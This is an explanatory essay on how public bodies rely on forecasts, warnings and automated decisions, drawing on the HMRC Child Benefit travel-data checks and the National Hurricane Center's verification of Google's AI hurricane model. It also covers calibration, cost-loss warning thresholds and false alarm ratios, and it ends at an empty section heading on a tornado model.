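# Reliance on AI in public services: forecasts, warnings, automated decisions and who answers for them

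## Forecasts, warnings and automated decisions, and what it means to rely on them

Governments use computer systems to forecast the weather, warn people of danger and decide who receives public money. Some apply a few rules that an official could work through on paper, while others are neural networks whose workings even specialists cannot follow. Either way, someone acts on a result without having worked it out. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, reviewed 200 government uses of artificial intelligence. The four largest groups, according to its *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), were public services, civic participation, the justice system, and law enforcement together with disaster management.

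An output is whatever such a system delivers to its user: a forecast, a warning, a score, a recommendation or a decision. A forecast states what will happen, or how probable it is, in a form that later events can confirm or refute. A warning tells people to act because a harmful event is likely enough to justify it. An automated decision is a ruling on a person's rights, money or duties that a computer system makes or in practice determines. The official is the person in a public body who receives an output and acts on it. The affected person is the member of the public whose safety or entitlements depend on that output.

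### From data to the affected person

Every output is one step in a process. Someone gathers data, a model (a set of rules or equations) turns the data into an output, an official acts on that output, and the action affects someone.

In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent 38 million farmers a forecast of when the monsoon would arrive, four weeks ahead. Farmers had usually relied on past experience and word of mouth, according to the Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative, the University of Chicago group that worked with the ministry. The group and its partners compared candidate models and found that two AI systems performed best, one from Google and one from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They combined both with historical rainfall observations, according to the University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*.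 Such models need testing because, as *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) points out, developers typically train them to reduce global error over periods of less than a day, and most learn rainfall from a dataset with known flaws. The comparison still found skilful forecasts. Outlook Business reports that India's own weather service now has a local onset forecast that combines AI with conventional models.

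That season the monsoon stalled for 20 days on its way north. The blended model predicted the pause, according to Precision Development's *Pioneering AI-powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers*, and farmers received weekly updates by text message. News of a stall serves as a warning to a farmer about to sow, because seed may not survive three weeks in dry ground. A forecast and a warning can be based on the same numbers, but a warning also requires somebody to judge that the harm is probable enough, and bad enough, to tell people to change their plans.

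The example of an automated decision comes from the United Kingdom. Child Benefit goes to about 6.9 million families, and a parent who moves abroad usually loses the right to it. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority that pays the benefit, gave claimants' details to the Home Office, the interior ministry. The Home Office compared them with airline passenger records and returned the names of people who seemed to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or more. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, describes this process, which compared two databases using a fixed threshold rather than machine learning.

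The data had known gaps. Airlines supply these records before departure, so a parent who cancelled a trip appeared to have left, and one who flew out and came home by ferry appeared not to have returned. During a pilot in 2024, experienced staff therefore searched payroll tax records for a current UK job and dropped any case where they found one. When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, it had only temporary staff available, judged the payroll search too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. By October it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants and written to ask them for proof of residence. As of April 2026 it had accepted 59% as eligible and ruled 38% ineligible.

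HMRC told the National Audit Office that it used no automated decision-making. It said staff suspended the payments themselves, following guidance, and weighed each claimant's evidence before a final ruling. That is a fair description of the final rulings, but it is harder to accept for the suspensions. The remaining early checks removed only 5% of the matches that the Home Office returned, so for almost everyone whose case HMRC opened, a match was in practice enough for staff to stop the money.

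### Fixed rules, statistical models and language models

Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, sort government systems into five types within three broad groups. A fixed-rule system applies instructions that people wrote in code, as HMRC's match did and as the benefits platforms of several US states do. A statistical model draws its rules from past data. An auditor can read the weights in some statistical models, such as the regression formula that Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Others, such as deep neural networks, are so complex that an auditor can only test how they behave. A large language model is also a statistical model, but its developers train it on a great mass of text to predict the next word and then adapt it to many tasks. An outside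 company usually builds it, so the public body that uses it neither controls the design nor sees all the training data. An agent is a large language model connected to other software so that it can carry out a series of steps by itself.

Simpler systems are not necessarily safer. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which charged welfare recipients with debts that many did not owe, used only arithmetic. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone out of work for more than six months. Anyone can read that rule, but it may still exclude women who have taken maternity leave. Bad data or a missing check can cause failures in any of these systems, so lessons from such failures in one system apply to the others. Lessons about explaining an individual result transfer less well, because nobody can retrace a neural network the way a clerk can retrace a fixed rule.

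A service is high-stakes when a wrong output can cause someone to lose their safety, liberty, health or livelihood, and when that person cannot quickly undo the loss or go elsewhere. Hurricane forecasts and the Australian assessment tool that sets how much home care an older person receives are both examples. The sum involved need not be large. Child Benefit pays £27.05 a week for a first child, and HMRC expected its enquiries to place only a small administrative burden on eligible parents. Some of those parents later told reporters about a sudden loss of income and the strain of proving where they lived. They could not apply elsewhere because no other agency pays Child Benefit.

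### Outputs that events check and outputs that they do not

A ministry's monsoon forecast doesn't affect when the rains arrive, so it can be checked against the weather. Rain gauges record the date, and people who had no part in the forecast can see the result. Checking still requires some judgement, because forecasters must agree on what counts as the onset before they can score anything, and one outcome is little evidence for or against a forecast of a 30% chance. But each forecast can be compared with the outcome within weeks, and after a few seasons there are many such comparisons.

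Refusing a benefit produces no such fact. HMRC's figures show the difficulty. In the pilot it ruled 54% of the matches it investigated ineligible, against 38% in the expanded scheme. HMRC's explanation is that, partway through the expansion, it began to let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without sending documents. The National Audit Office thinks it likely that this lowered the standard of proof. If so, the measured error rate moved with HMRC's own rules of evidence, while the number of parents who had really left the country stayed unknown. (The expansion also covered five years of travel where the pilot had covered one, so the two groups may have differed from the start.)

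HMRC also ended payments to people who did not reply to its letter, so its total of ineligible claims may include parents who were entitled to the money. Payments that wrongly continued are even harder to detect. A parent who moved abroad by ferry would not have appeared in the airline data, and HMRC would have had no reason to ask.

A benefit decision can still be checked, but someone has to reopen a sample of cases or hear an appeal, and in HMRC's scheme much of that work fell to the parents. Even if a weather service never examined its own record, the public would soon tell it about its failures, whereas a benefits agency can go for years without learning of its own.

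### Reliance, trust, trustworthiness and accountability

Reliance means acting on an output without independently confirming that it is right. This conduct is distinct from trust, which is the attitude of expecting a system or institution to perform as it should.

Many philosophers distinguish trust from reliance more strictly than everyday speech does, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains. For Annette Baier, people who trust depend on another's goodwill. Katherine Hawley replaces goodwill with commitment. Suppose a man regularly brings too much lunch to work and a colleague eats the leftovers. The colleague relies on him, but has no grounds to feel betrayed on the day he brings less, because he never committed to feeding anyone. Karen Jones concludes that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, which in her view include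 government bodies. Paul Faulkner accommodates the everyday usage with "predictive trust", which is reliance plus a belief that the thing will perform. When predictive trust fails, the fitting response is disappointment.

The stricter view is partly right about public services. A parent who loses a payment because of a faulty passenger record has a grievance against HMRC, which had undertaken to pay the right people, and not against the record. "Betrayal" may be too strong a word for HMRC's failure. Baier herself wrote that trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down", a qualification that most later writers have ignored, according to *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*.

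People often rely on things they do not trust. In the OECD's 2025 survey, 35% of respondents were not confident that government use of AI would lead to any of six good outcomes, including lower costs, fair treatment and human control of critical decisions. This group is not uniformly hostile, since it would also include anyone who gave a neutral answer to every question. One of these respondents might still use a government website's pension calculation to decide when to retire, without trusting it, because there is no other way to learn the figure.

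A person or system is trustworthy if it performs as it should, whether or not anyone trusts it. Polls cannot measure this. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill mocks the advertiser's argument that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong, and observes that trustworthiness is much harder to establish than trust because untrustworthy people have to hide that they are untrustworthy. New York City's MyCity chatbot, built on language models from outside companies, was supposed to guide business owners through local regulations, but it wrongly indicated that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. A restaurant owner who believed this because the chatbot belonged to the city would have trusted something untrustworthy.

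Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, calls this body a forum; it may be a court, a parliament or an audit office. Bovens uses "consequences" rather than "sanctions" partly because forums often approve of what they hear. An agency can therefore be accountable without being at fault. For example, HMRC had to put the results of its pilot before a cross-government board, which could have declined to back a wider scheme but recommended going ahead. After the expansion went wrong, HMRC had to explain itself again, and the Public Accounts Committee notes that Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised its approach as cavalier.

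### Two agencies, one of which has checked

Two hypothetical benefits agencies, East and West, each use a system to pick out claims for refusal, and each system is right in 95 cases out of 100. Before East started using its system, it had experienced staff decide a sample of old claims again without seeing the system's output, then compared their decisions with the system's. West accepted the vendor's assurance and has never checked its system's accuracy. Are both agencies justified in relying on their systems?

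Judged by results, they do, because a claimant runs the same risk of a wrong refusal in either place. East spent money on a test that turned out to change nobody's payment, and the test is no comfort to an entitled person whom East still refuses.

Only East had good grounds for relying on its system when it acted. West would have acted the same way if its system had been right in only 60 cases out of 100. Its claimants have been lucky that the system was more accurate than that, and West should not have left their income to chance.

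Someone who cares about results can answer that checking is worth the effort over time. If the data change and accuracy falls, only East has a way to find out. This narrows the disagreement but doesn't end it, because if nothing changed, the same person would have to say that West had done nothing wrong.

But the story assumes that both systems are right 95 times in 100, which neither the claimants nor West's officials know. If the systems forecast rain, people could soon work out their accuracy by comparing the forecasts with the weather. With refusals of benefit, nobody could know how accurate West's system is until somebody did the checking that West skipped. So even a person who cares only about results has to ask West for its grounds.

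English judges have dealt with an agency much like West. Edward Bridges challenged South Wales Police over its trials of automated facial recognition, and in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) the Court of Appeal found the trials unlawful. This was partly because the police had not met the public sector equality duty, which obliges public bodies to consider how a policy may affect people of different races and sexes. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Public sector equality duty and bias in algorithms* (2020) stresses that there was no evidence that the software was biased. However, the police had never tried to find out whether it was. The manufacturer, citing commercial confidentiality, would not release the details needed for a test. The court thought the refusal understandable, but held that the police still had to meet the duty and could not delegate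 it.

The judges called this a duty of process, not outcome. *PSED* (Goudie, 2020) summarises the two reasons they gave for caring about process. Good processes tend to produce better-informed and therefore better decisions, a reason that anyone who judges by results can accept. They also help to make public authorities accountable whatever the outcome, a reason that would count against West even if its system never made a mistake. The ruling on this point concerned only discrimination, so it does not make every unchecked output unlawful.

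## How a forecast earns reliance through its track record

Verification means systematically comparing past outputs with what turned out to be true. The US National Hurricane Center, which forecasts tropical storms in the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, verifies its forecasts every year. It issues a forecast for each active storm every six hours, scores them all after the season and publishes the scores, good and bad. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) covers the 2025 season, the first in which the Center used AI models in its daily forecasting.

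### Error, baseline and skill

A hurricane forecast gives the position of the storm's centre and its intensity (its strongest sustained wind) at set times up to five days ahead. The lead time is the interval between the forecast and the moment it describes. After the season, analysts review the observations and settle on a path and wind speed for each storm, called the "best track". Track error is the distance between the forecast and best-track positions at the same hour, in nautical miles (1.85 km each). Intensity error is the difference between the forecast and best-track wind speeds, in knots (nautical miles per hour).

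Errors alone can mislead, because some storms are easier to forecast than others. The Center therefore also runs a deliberately simple model, CLIPER5, which projects each storm's path from its current motion and the behaviour of past storms, with no information about the surrounding atmosphere. This is the "no-skill" baseline. Skill is the percentage by which the forecast's error is smaller than the baseline's:

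skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

In the Atlantic in 2025, the Center's 12-hour forecasts missed by 20 nautical miles on average, with a skill of 52%. This means their average error was 52% smaller than the baseline's, which the Center puts at 41.5 miles. At 48 hours, the forecasts' average error was 53 miles, but their skill was higher, at 72%, because the baseline's error had grown faster, to 191 miles.

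The Center's five-day intensity forecasts had larger errors in 2025 but showed more skill. They were wrong by 20.4 knots on average, 50% more than over the previous five years. Many storms strengthened abruptly that year, and the baseline's error rose by 90%, so the forecasts' skill relative to the baseline rose from 32% to 46%.

The best track is partly a judgement. Analysts smooth out short wobbles, so the official path can lie five or ten miles from the eye's actual position at a given hour. That gap is trivial for forecasts made five days ahead but matters more at 12 hours, where less than a mile separated the leading forecasts of 2025.

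### Google's model and the official forecast in 2025

Most of the models that hurricane forecasters consult start from current conditions and solve physics equations for how the atmosphere moves. Google DeepMind's model is a neural network trained on decades of global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 past storms. It produces an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ slightly from one another, and the Center scores their average. The table gives the average track errors, in nautical miles, that Cangialosi and colleagues report for cases where both the Center and the model made a forecast.

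| Lead time | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, Google | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 20.4 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| 24 hours | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 hours | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 hours | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 hours | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 hours | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

In the Atlantic, the model's forecasts were clearly better than the Center's one to three days ahead and slightly worse at five days. In the Pacific, the Center's were marginally better at one day, but the model's were far better at four and five. Their intensity forecasts were similarly accurate in the Atlantic, but the Center's were better at every lead time in the eastern Pacific.

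The model's developers make a larger claim in a paper published in *Nature* in August 2026. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), which summarises the paper's main result, the model's three-day forecasts of storms from 2023 and 2024 were as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. This compares the model with other individual models, which the Center's forecasters usually beat as well. The gain over the official forecast was smaller, about nine hours for the Atlantic in 2025. By interpolation between the Center's figures, the model's error at 72 hours equals the official error at about 63 hours.

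The supplement to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, by Alet, Andersson and colleagues, lists Cangialosi and Martinez among its authors, so two of the people who scored the model for the government also helped write it up with Google. This is a fairly mild reason to want outside checks, since measuring the distance between two points on a map leaves an assessor little discretion.

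### How the model entered the official forecast

The Center added AI models to the sources it already used. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett describes a period of testing and learning through 2024 and 2025. Forecasters began consulting AI models in late June 2025. In 2026 the Center added Google's model to some of its consensus aids, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Consensus aids blend several models' forecasts. Some are plain averages, while others, such as the Center's HCCA, weight each model by its past performance and correct its known biases.

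Hurricane Melissa, which devastated Jamaica, did much to build the forecasters' confidence. In October 2025, when its winds were still only 80 miles per hour, they relied largely on Google's projections to predict that it would reach Category 5, the top of the scale, according to KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*.

A year later they relied on the model again. Three days before Hurricane Isaias came ashore, the main European and American physics-based models predicted that it would hit Louisiana or Mississippi. Google's model had predicted landfall further east, in Florida, since the Center's first bulletin, and the Center shaped its forecast accordingly. Isaias struck near Destin, Florida, on the night of 9 October 2026 as a Category 2 hurricane and killed at least four people. Infobae's *El modelo de IA de Google acertó la ruta del huracán Isaias*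 (2026) cites an analysis by the firm HurriLab, which found that the physics-based models had predicted landfall more than a day too late. Google's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours.

Human forecasters did better than Google's model at predicting the storm's strength. The Center's director, Michael Brennan, said the official intensity forecast was 20% to 40% more accurate. He also said the model had done poorly at forecasting the track of another 2026 storm, Hurricane Simon in the eastern Pacific. Simon attracted much less attention than Isaias, so a reader who followed only the news would overrate the model.

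### Good on track, poor on intensity

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, whose physics-based model many forecasters regard as the world's best, also runs an AI model. In 2025 the AI model predicted hurricane tracks more accurately than both the physics-based model and the official US forecast. But it had no skill in predicting intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). A forecaster who relied on it for a storm's winds because it had predicted tracks well would have made a serious mistake.

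Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* that the model's wind speed forecasts were almost 29 knots too low on average. With that error, a Category 3 hurricane with winds of 100 knots would be forecast as a Category 1. They attribute the error to the model's coarse grid, which blurs the compact core where the strongest winds blow, and to a training method that favours smooth forecasts. The grid cannot be the whole explanation, because Google's model uses one just as coarse, with points about 28 km apart. The difference is that Google also trained its model directly on the recorded wind speeds of past storms.

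Because the fault was consistent, it could be corrected. Maier-Gerber and colleagues trained a second, smaller system on storms from 2016 to 2024 to predict the first one's errors, then tested it on storms from 2025. The bias shrank from 29 knots to about 2, and the average error fell to roughly a third. Building the correction required years of forecasts to compare with real storms.

### Calibration

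Many forecasts give a probability instead of a single position. The Center estimates, in steps of 10%, the chance that each patch of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone within two days and within seven. To check the 30% forecasts, analysts collect all of them and count how often a cyclone formed. If one formed about 30% of the time, and the other stated probabilities also match how often cyclones formed, the forecasts are calibrated. The numbers in this table are invented.

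| Stated probability | Forecasts issued | Storms that formed | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| 30% | 200 | 62 | 31% |
| 60% | 100 | 58 | 58% |
| 80% | 100 | 90 | 90% |

This forecaster is well calibrated up to 60%, but its 80% figure is too low, so anyone who relied on it would underestimate the danger. The Center's 664 formation forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025 had a milder version of the same fault. Its two-day probabilities were generally well calibrated but slightly too low between 70% and 90%, and its seven-day probabilities were too low between 10% and 30%.

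Calibration is not enough to make a forecast useful. If a fifth of all disturbances become storms, a forecaster who says 20% every time will be perfectly calibrated and will never help anyone to tell a dangerous disturbance from a harmless one. Users need probabilities that are calibrated and that also differ from case to case. (How high a probability should trigger a warning is a further decision, which depends on the costs of false alarms and of missed storms.)

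An ensemble estimates the probability of an event as the share of its forecasts in which the event happens, so 15 out of 50 gives 30%. In 2026 Google raised its ensemble from 50 forecasts per storm to up to 1,000, which lowered the smallest nonzero probability it can give from 2% to 0.1%. This could help with rare events such as sudden strengthening, but adding forecasts will not remove a fault that they all share.

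### Should the forecaster defer to the model?

A simple argument from the 2025 scores is that the forecaster should defer to the model, because the model's average error is lower, past averages predict how it will do on the next storm, and the forecaster adds nothing.

The claim about average error is largely true for storm tracks. It held for Atlantic forecasts up to four days ahead in 2025. In early September 2026 the model was again more accurate than the Center, by as much as 30% at five days, according to figures in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The claim is not true in general for intensity, as the eastern Pacific shows. The 59 five-day Atlantic forecasts in the comparison also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they came from at most 11 storms and forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend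 to have similar errors. A single hurricane can distort a season's average. Melissa alone raised the errors of the main American physics-based model by 20% to 30% at lead times of four to seven days.

It is harder to say whether past averages predict the next storm. The National Hurricane Center assumes they do when it draws the forecast cone on its maps. It sizes the circles that make up the cone so that two-thirds of its forecast errors over the past five years would fall inside them. For a 72-hour Atlantic forecast in 2026, the radius is 95 nautical miles. This method works over many storms, but the centre of the storm should still lie outside the circle about one time in three.

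Google's record is much shorter than five years and covers more than one model. In September 2025, partway through the season, the company changed the software that extracts storm tracks from the network's output, and Alet and colleagues found that the new version forecast intensity noticeably better. A newer model, WeatherNext 3, was already in use by the time of Isaias. Developers can test each version on old storms that it has not seen in training, which gives it something like a record from the first day. These tests are useful, but developers run them knowing what happened, and only live forecasts rule out the chance that hindsight influenced which model they chose.

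Physics-based models offer a reason for confidence besides their track record, because the equations of motion hold even in weather nobody has seen before. AI models offer much less of this assurance. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist who has advised the Center, said in KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) that meteorologists do not know why such a model gets a forecast right or wrong. The case for relying on an AI model therefore rests almost entirely on its track record, which is least informative about events unlike those it covers.

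In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three leading AI models with the European Centre's physics-based model. They used weather data for 1979 to 2017 to find the record heat, cold and wind for each place and calendar month, then tested the models on occasions in 2018 and 2020 when the weather broke those records, including 162,751 heat records in 2020. The AI models were mostly more accurate across all weather, but the physics-based model was more accurate on the records at almost every lead time. The further the weather went beyond the old record, the more the AI models underestimated it. Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody should yet rely on such AI models alone for early warnings.

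Other researchers have since disputed how far the result extends. The AI models in the study each gave a single forecast. Developers usually train such models to minimise either squared error, which rewards predicting the mean of the possible outcomes, or absolute error, which rewards predicting the median. If the record is 40°C and tomorrow is equally likely to reach 35°C, 38°C or 42°C, a model trained either way will forecast about 38°C, even though there is a one in three chance of a record. An ensemble of forecasts can put a third of them above 40°C. Scoring only the days on which a record was broken also favours models that predict records too often, because it ignores their false alarms. Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem and ran a second test on cases where the forecast exceeded the record, with the same result.

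Zhang then joined a team that tested how the choice of score affects the comparison. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the physics-based model tended to do better when they scored only the extremes that happened, while AI models generally did better on scores that also counted false alarms. The AI models missed more records, and the physics-based model raised more false alarms. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) similarly reports that, after statistical recalibration, one of the three AI models, GraphCast, outperformed the physics-based model on every type of record. However, that result measures potential, and a forecaster on duty has to use the forecast as issued.

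Ensembles have done better without such help. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, examined heat over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. For WeatherNext 2, a close relative of Google's hurricane model, the figure was 9% to 17%. WeatherNext 2's probabilities were also better calibrated. Records occurred 3% less often than it had indicated, but 48% more often than the physics-based ensemble had indicated. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, confirmed the advantage for heat and cold, but found that it faded for wind as the records became more extreme.

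This answers much of the original worry about heat. It is less reassuring about hurricanes, where wind causes much of the damage, and none of these studies tested hurricanes specifically. Physics World reports that the original research team is now examining ensembles too.

The argument is weakest where it claims that the forecaster adds nothing. Forecasters predicted the intensity of Isaias more accurately than the model did. Their forecasts are also steadier. A model's forecast can swing back and forth every six or twelve hours, but a county that has begun an evacuation cannot easily reverse it and then start again. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, Google's model had the lowest average track error, but its forecasts jumped about while the Center's moved gradually east. James Franklin, a former head of the Center's forecasting branch, thought the official forecast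 had settled on the right track sooner.

A forecaster who waits to see whether a shift is real will be late when it is, and the Center accepts some loss of accuracy for the sake of consistency. In track forecasts, the loss at long lead times in 2026 was large. Verification can measure the loss, but it can't determine how many miles of accuracy are worth giving up for a steady forecast, because that depends on what emergency managers do with the forecast. The models are not always less steady than the forecasters. Brennan said that forecasters trusted the AI guidance on Isaias partly because it had been more consistent than the physics-based models.

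Even if the model is better on average and its record will hold, it does not follow that the forecaster should defer to it. The forecaster can instead use a blend that weights models by performance, which gives a better model more influence without discarding the information in the others. If two forecasts have independent errors that average out to zero, the best blend weights each in inverse proportion to its mean squared error. With typical errors of 60 and 80 miles, the weights are 64% and 36%, and the blend's typical error is 48 miles. The blend is more accurate than even the better forecast because the independent errors partly cancel.

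In practice, models' errors are correlated. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models tended to fail on the same events, perhaps because they were trained on the same data, so adding a second AI model to a blend may help less than keeping a physics-based one. The blend's weights are also based on past performance, so they can be too low for a model that is improving fast. In September 2026, Google's model was still forecasting track better than HCCA four and five days ahead. That is a good reason to weight it heavily for track, as forecasters did with Isaias, but not to follow it on every storm and for every quantity.

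### The observations behind the record

Google's model starts each forecast from the European Centre's estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, which a physics-based system assembles from observations by satellites, aircraft, weather balloons and surface stations. The model was also trained on historical data produced in a similar way. If the observations get worse, the model will start from a less accurate estimate, and a good record built on better data will no longer show how accurate its forecasts are.

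From 2021 to 2025, the Center's track forecasts were more accurate at every lead time when US coastal watches and warnings were in effect. Cangialosi and colleagues attribute this to the extra observations available at such times, for example from aircraft that fly into the storm. This explanation is plausible but not proven, since storms near the US coast may differ from those in mid-ocean in other ways.

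Analysts also use observations to score the forecasts. The Center cannot fully verify its forecasts of how far a storm's winds extend, because there are too few measurements over much of the Atlantic. Google's researchers left the distance from the storm's centre to its strongest winds out of their published results for the same reason. Fewer observations can therefore make forecasts worse and make the decline harder to detect.

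In spring 2025 the US National Weather Service, short of staff after the Trump administration's cuts to the federal workforce, reduced balloon launches at several stations. Five former directors of the service warned in an open letter that understaffing could cost lives. That June the Defense Department said it would stop sharing microwave data from its weather satellites, which show a storm's inner structure through cloud and at night. After meteorologists objected, it agreed to continue. Critics argued that such data are hardest to replace when a storm is strengthening quickly, and that forecasters would discover the gap only when it was too late. Government officials replied that the Weather Service was still carrying out its core mission and that the microwave data were one source among many.

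Defenders of the cuts can also point out that the Center's Atlantic track forecasts in 2025 were more accurate than the five-year average at every lead time. These results are good evidence against a collapse in accuracy, but they don't show that the cuts did no harm, because forecasters gained Google's model in the same season and improvements from it could have hidden a loss from missing data. A better test would run the same model on the same storms with and without the disputed observations, and score both sets of forecasts.

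## When to issue a warning, and whether people heed it

A warning combines a forecast with a judgement about harm, so two forecasters can agree that the chance of a tornado is 3% and still disagree about whether to send people to their basements.

### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists make this judgement explicit with the cost-loss rule. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, imagine someone who can take a precaution at cost C to avoid a loss L. The precaution costs C whether or not the event happens. Without it, the person loses L if the event happens, which has probability p, so the expected loss is p × L. Acting is cheaper on average when

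C < p × L, or equivalently p > C / L

Suppose a precaution costs 1 and avoids a loss of 50. Acting is worthwhile when the chance of that loss is above 1/50, or 2%, so a 3% chance justifies it. Over 100 such occasions, acting every time costs 100, while never acting costs about 150 (three events at 50 each). Ninety-seven of the precautions will be unnecessary, but taking them is still the right policy.

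In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) apply the rule to Aesop's fable. They price an hour's work by six villagers at $60 and the loss of three sheep at $600, so the boy should have called for help whenever he thought the chance of a wolf was above 10%. Up to nine in ten of his calls could then have been false even if he was honest.

L is harder to quantify when people may die. Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms*, cite benchmarks of $2.7 million per life in New Zealand and $12.5 million in the United States. If closing a volcano to visitors costs $500,000 and would save ten lives in an eruption, the threshold is about 1.9% using the New Zealand figure and 0.4% using the American one. A 1% chance of an eruption would therefore justify closing the volcano under the American figure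 but not under the New Zealand one.

A public warning also has to serve people who face different burdens in acting on it. A family can get to the basement in a few minutes, but a hospital puts some patients at risk by moving them. Roulston and Smith point out that anyone who issues a yes-or-no warning assumes a single cost-loss ratio for everyone who receives it. They would prefer forecasters to publish probabilities and let users decide. Probabilities are more useful to an electricity company with staff to do the calculations than to a family with ten minutes to find shelter.

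Researchers use the same rule to measure what a forecast is worth. A score of 0 means the forecast is no more useful than knowing how often the event usually happens, and 1 means the forecast is perfect. Palmer and Richardson scored the European Centre's forecasts of summer rain in 2014. The ensemble was worth more than the single high-resolution forecast at every cost-loss ratio, and the single forecast had no value for users with very low or very high ratios. The single forecast indicates only rain or no rain, which is little help to a user who needs to act on a 5% chance.

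Papers on AI weather models have adopted this score, including *GenCast* (2023), which presents a global ensemble model, and *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which presents a model that forecasts extreme rain up to six hours ahead. For each cost-loss ratio, *MW-Nowcast* reports the value at whichever probability threshold worked best on the test data. Users have to choose a threshold in advance and may get less value.

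The rule also needs calibrated probabilities, which machine-learning systems do not always produce. Ardid and colleagues tested eruption forecasts for Whakaari in New Zealand and found that the authorities would save the most money by acting only on scores above 0.89. In one analysis, they assumed that a false alarm would cost $0.5 million and that one missed eruption in five would cost $20 million, an average of $4 million per missed eruption. With a calibrated probability, those figures would put the threshold at 12.5%. The gap between the two thresholds suggests that officials should treat the score as an alarm level, not as the chance of an eruption.

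Even so, the forecasts could have been useful. An eruption of Ontake in Japan killed 63 people in 2014. The study estimates that acting on the model's alerts would have cut the losses by about 90%, despite 40 false alarms. The estimate comes from a reconstruction of a single eruption and assumes that the authorities would have closed the summit after every alert and that hikers would have obeyed.

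### Detection, false alarms and rare events

A warning system can produce a hit (a warning followed by the event), a false alarm (a warning with no event), a miss (an event with no warning) or a correct silence (no warning and no event). The detection rate is the share of events that had a warning: hits / (hits + misses). The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that had no event: false alarms / (hits + false alarms). This ratio is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, which is the share of occasions without an event when the system gave a warning.

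The difference matters most when the event is rare. For example, a system might detect 90% of events, have a false positive rate of only 5%, and be used on 10,000 occasions, with the event happening on 1% of them.

| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No warning | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 warnings come true, about 15%, so the false alarm ratio is 85%, even though the system correctly issues no warning on 95% of uneventful occasions. Uneventful occasions outnumber events 99 to 1, so even a 5% false positive rate produces more false alarms than hits. For half the warnings to come true, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9%.

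These warnings are still well worth having if acting on one costs 1 and the avoidable loss is 50. Acting on all 585 costs 585, and the ten missed events cost another 500, for a total of 1,085. Never acting would cost 5,000. Suppose the forecasters become stricter, so that the false positive rate drops to 1% but the system detects only 60 events. The share of warnings that come true rises to 38%. Anyone who judged the two systems by their false alarms would choose the stricter one, even though its total cost is nearly twice as high, at 2,159.

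The US National Weather Service has three published targets for its tornado warnings: a detection rate of at least 72%, a false alarm ratio of no more than 71% and an average of at least 13 minutes' notice (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025, *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*). To measure detection, the service divides each tornado's path into one-minute segments and calculates the share that lay inside a current warning. It met its false alarm target in 9 of the 12 years evaluated but consistently missed the other two targets.

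A deliberate change in the threshold for issuing warnings may explain part of this pattern. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that forecasters had started requiring stronger evidence before warning, though their skill had not changed. They raised fewer false alarms, but they missed more tornadoes and gave people less time. Unless their skill improves, forecasters can reduce one kind of error only by making more of the other.

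### How Pittsburgh's forecasters came to use an AI tornado model

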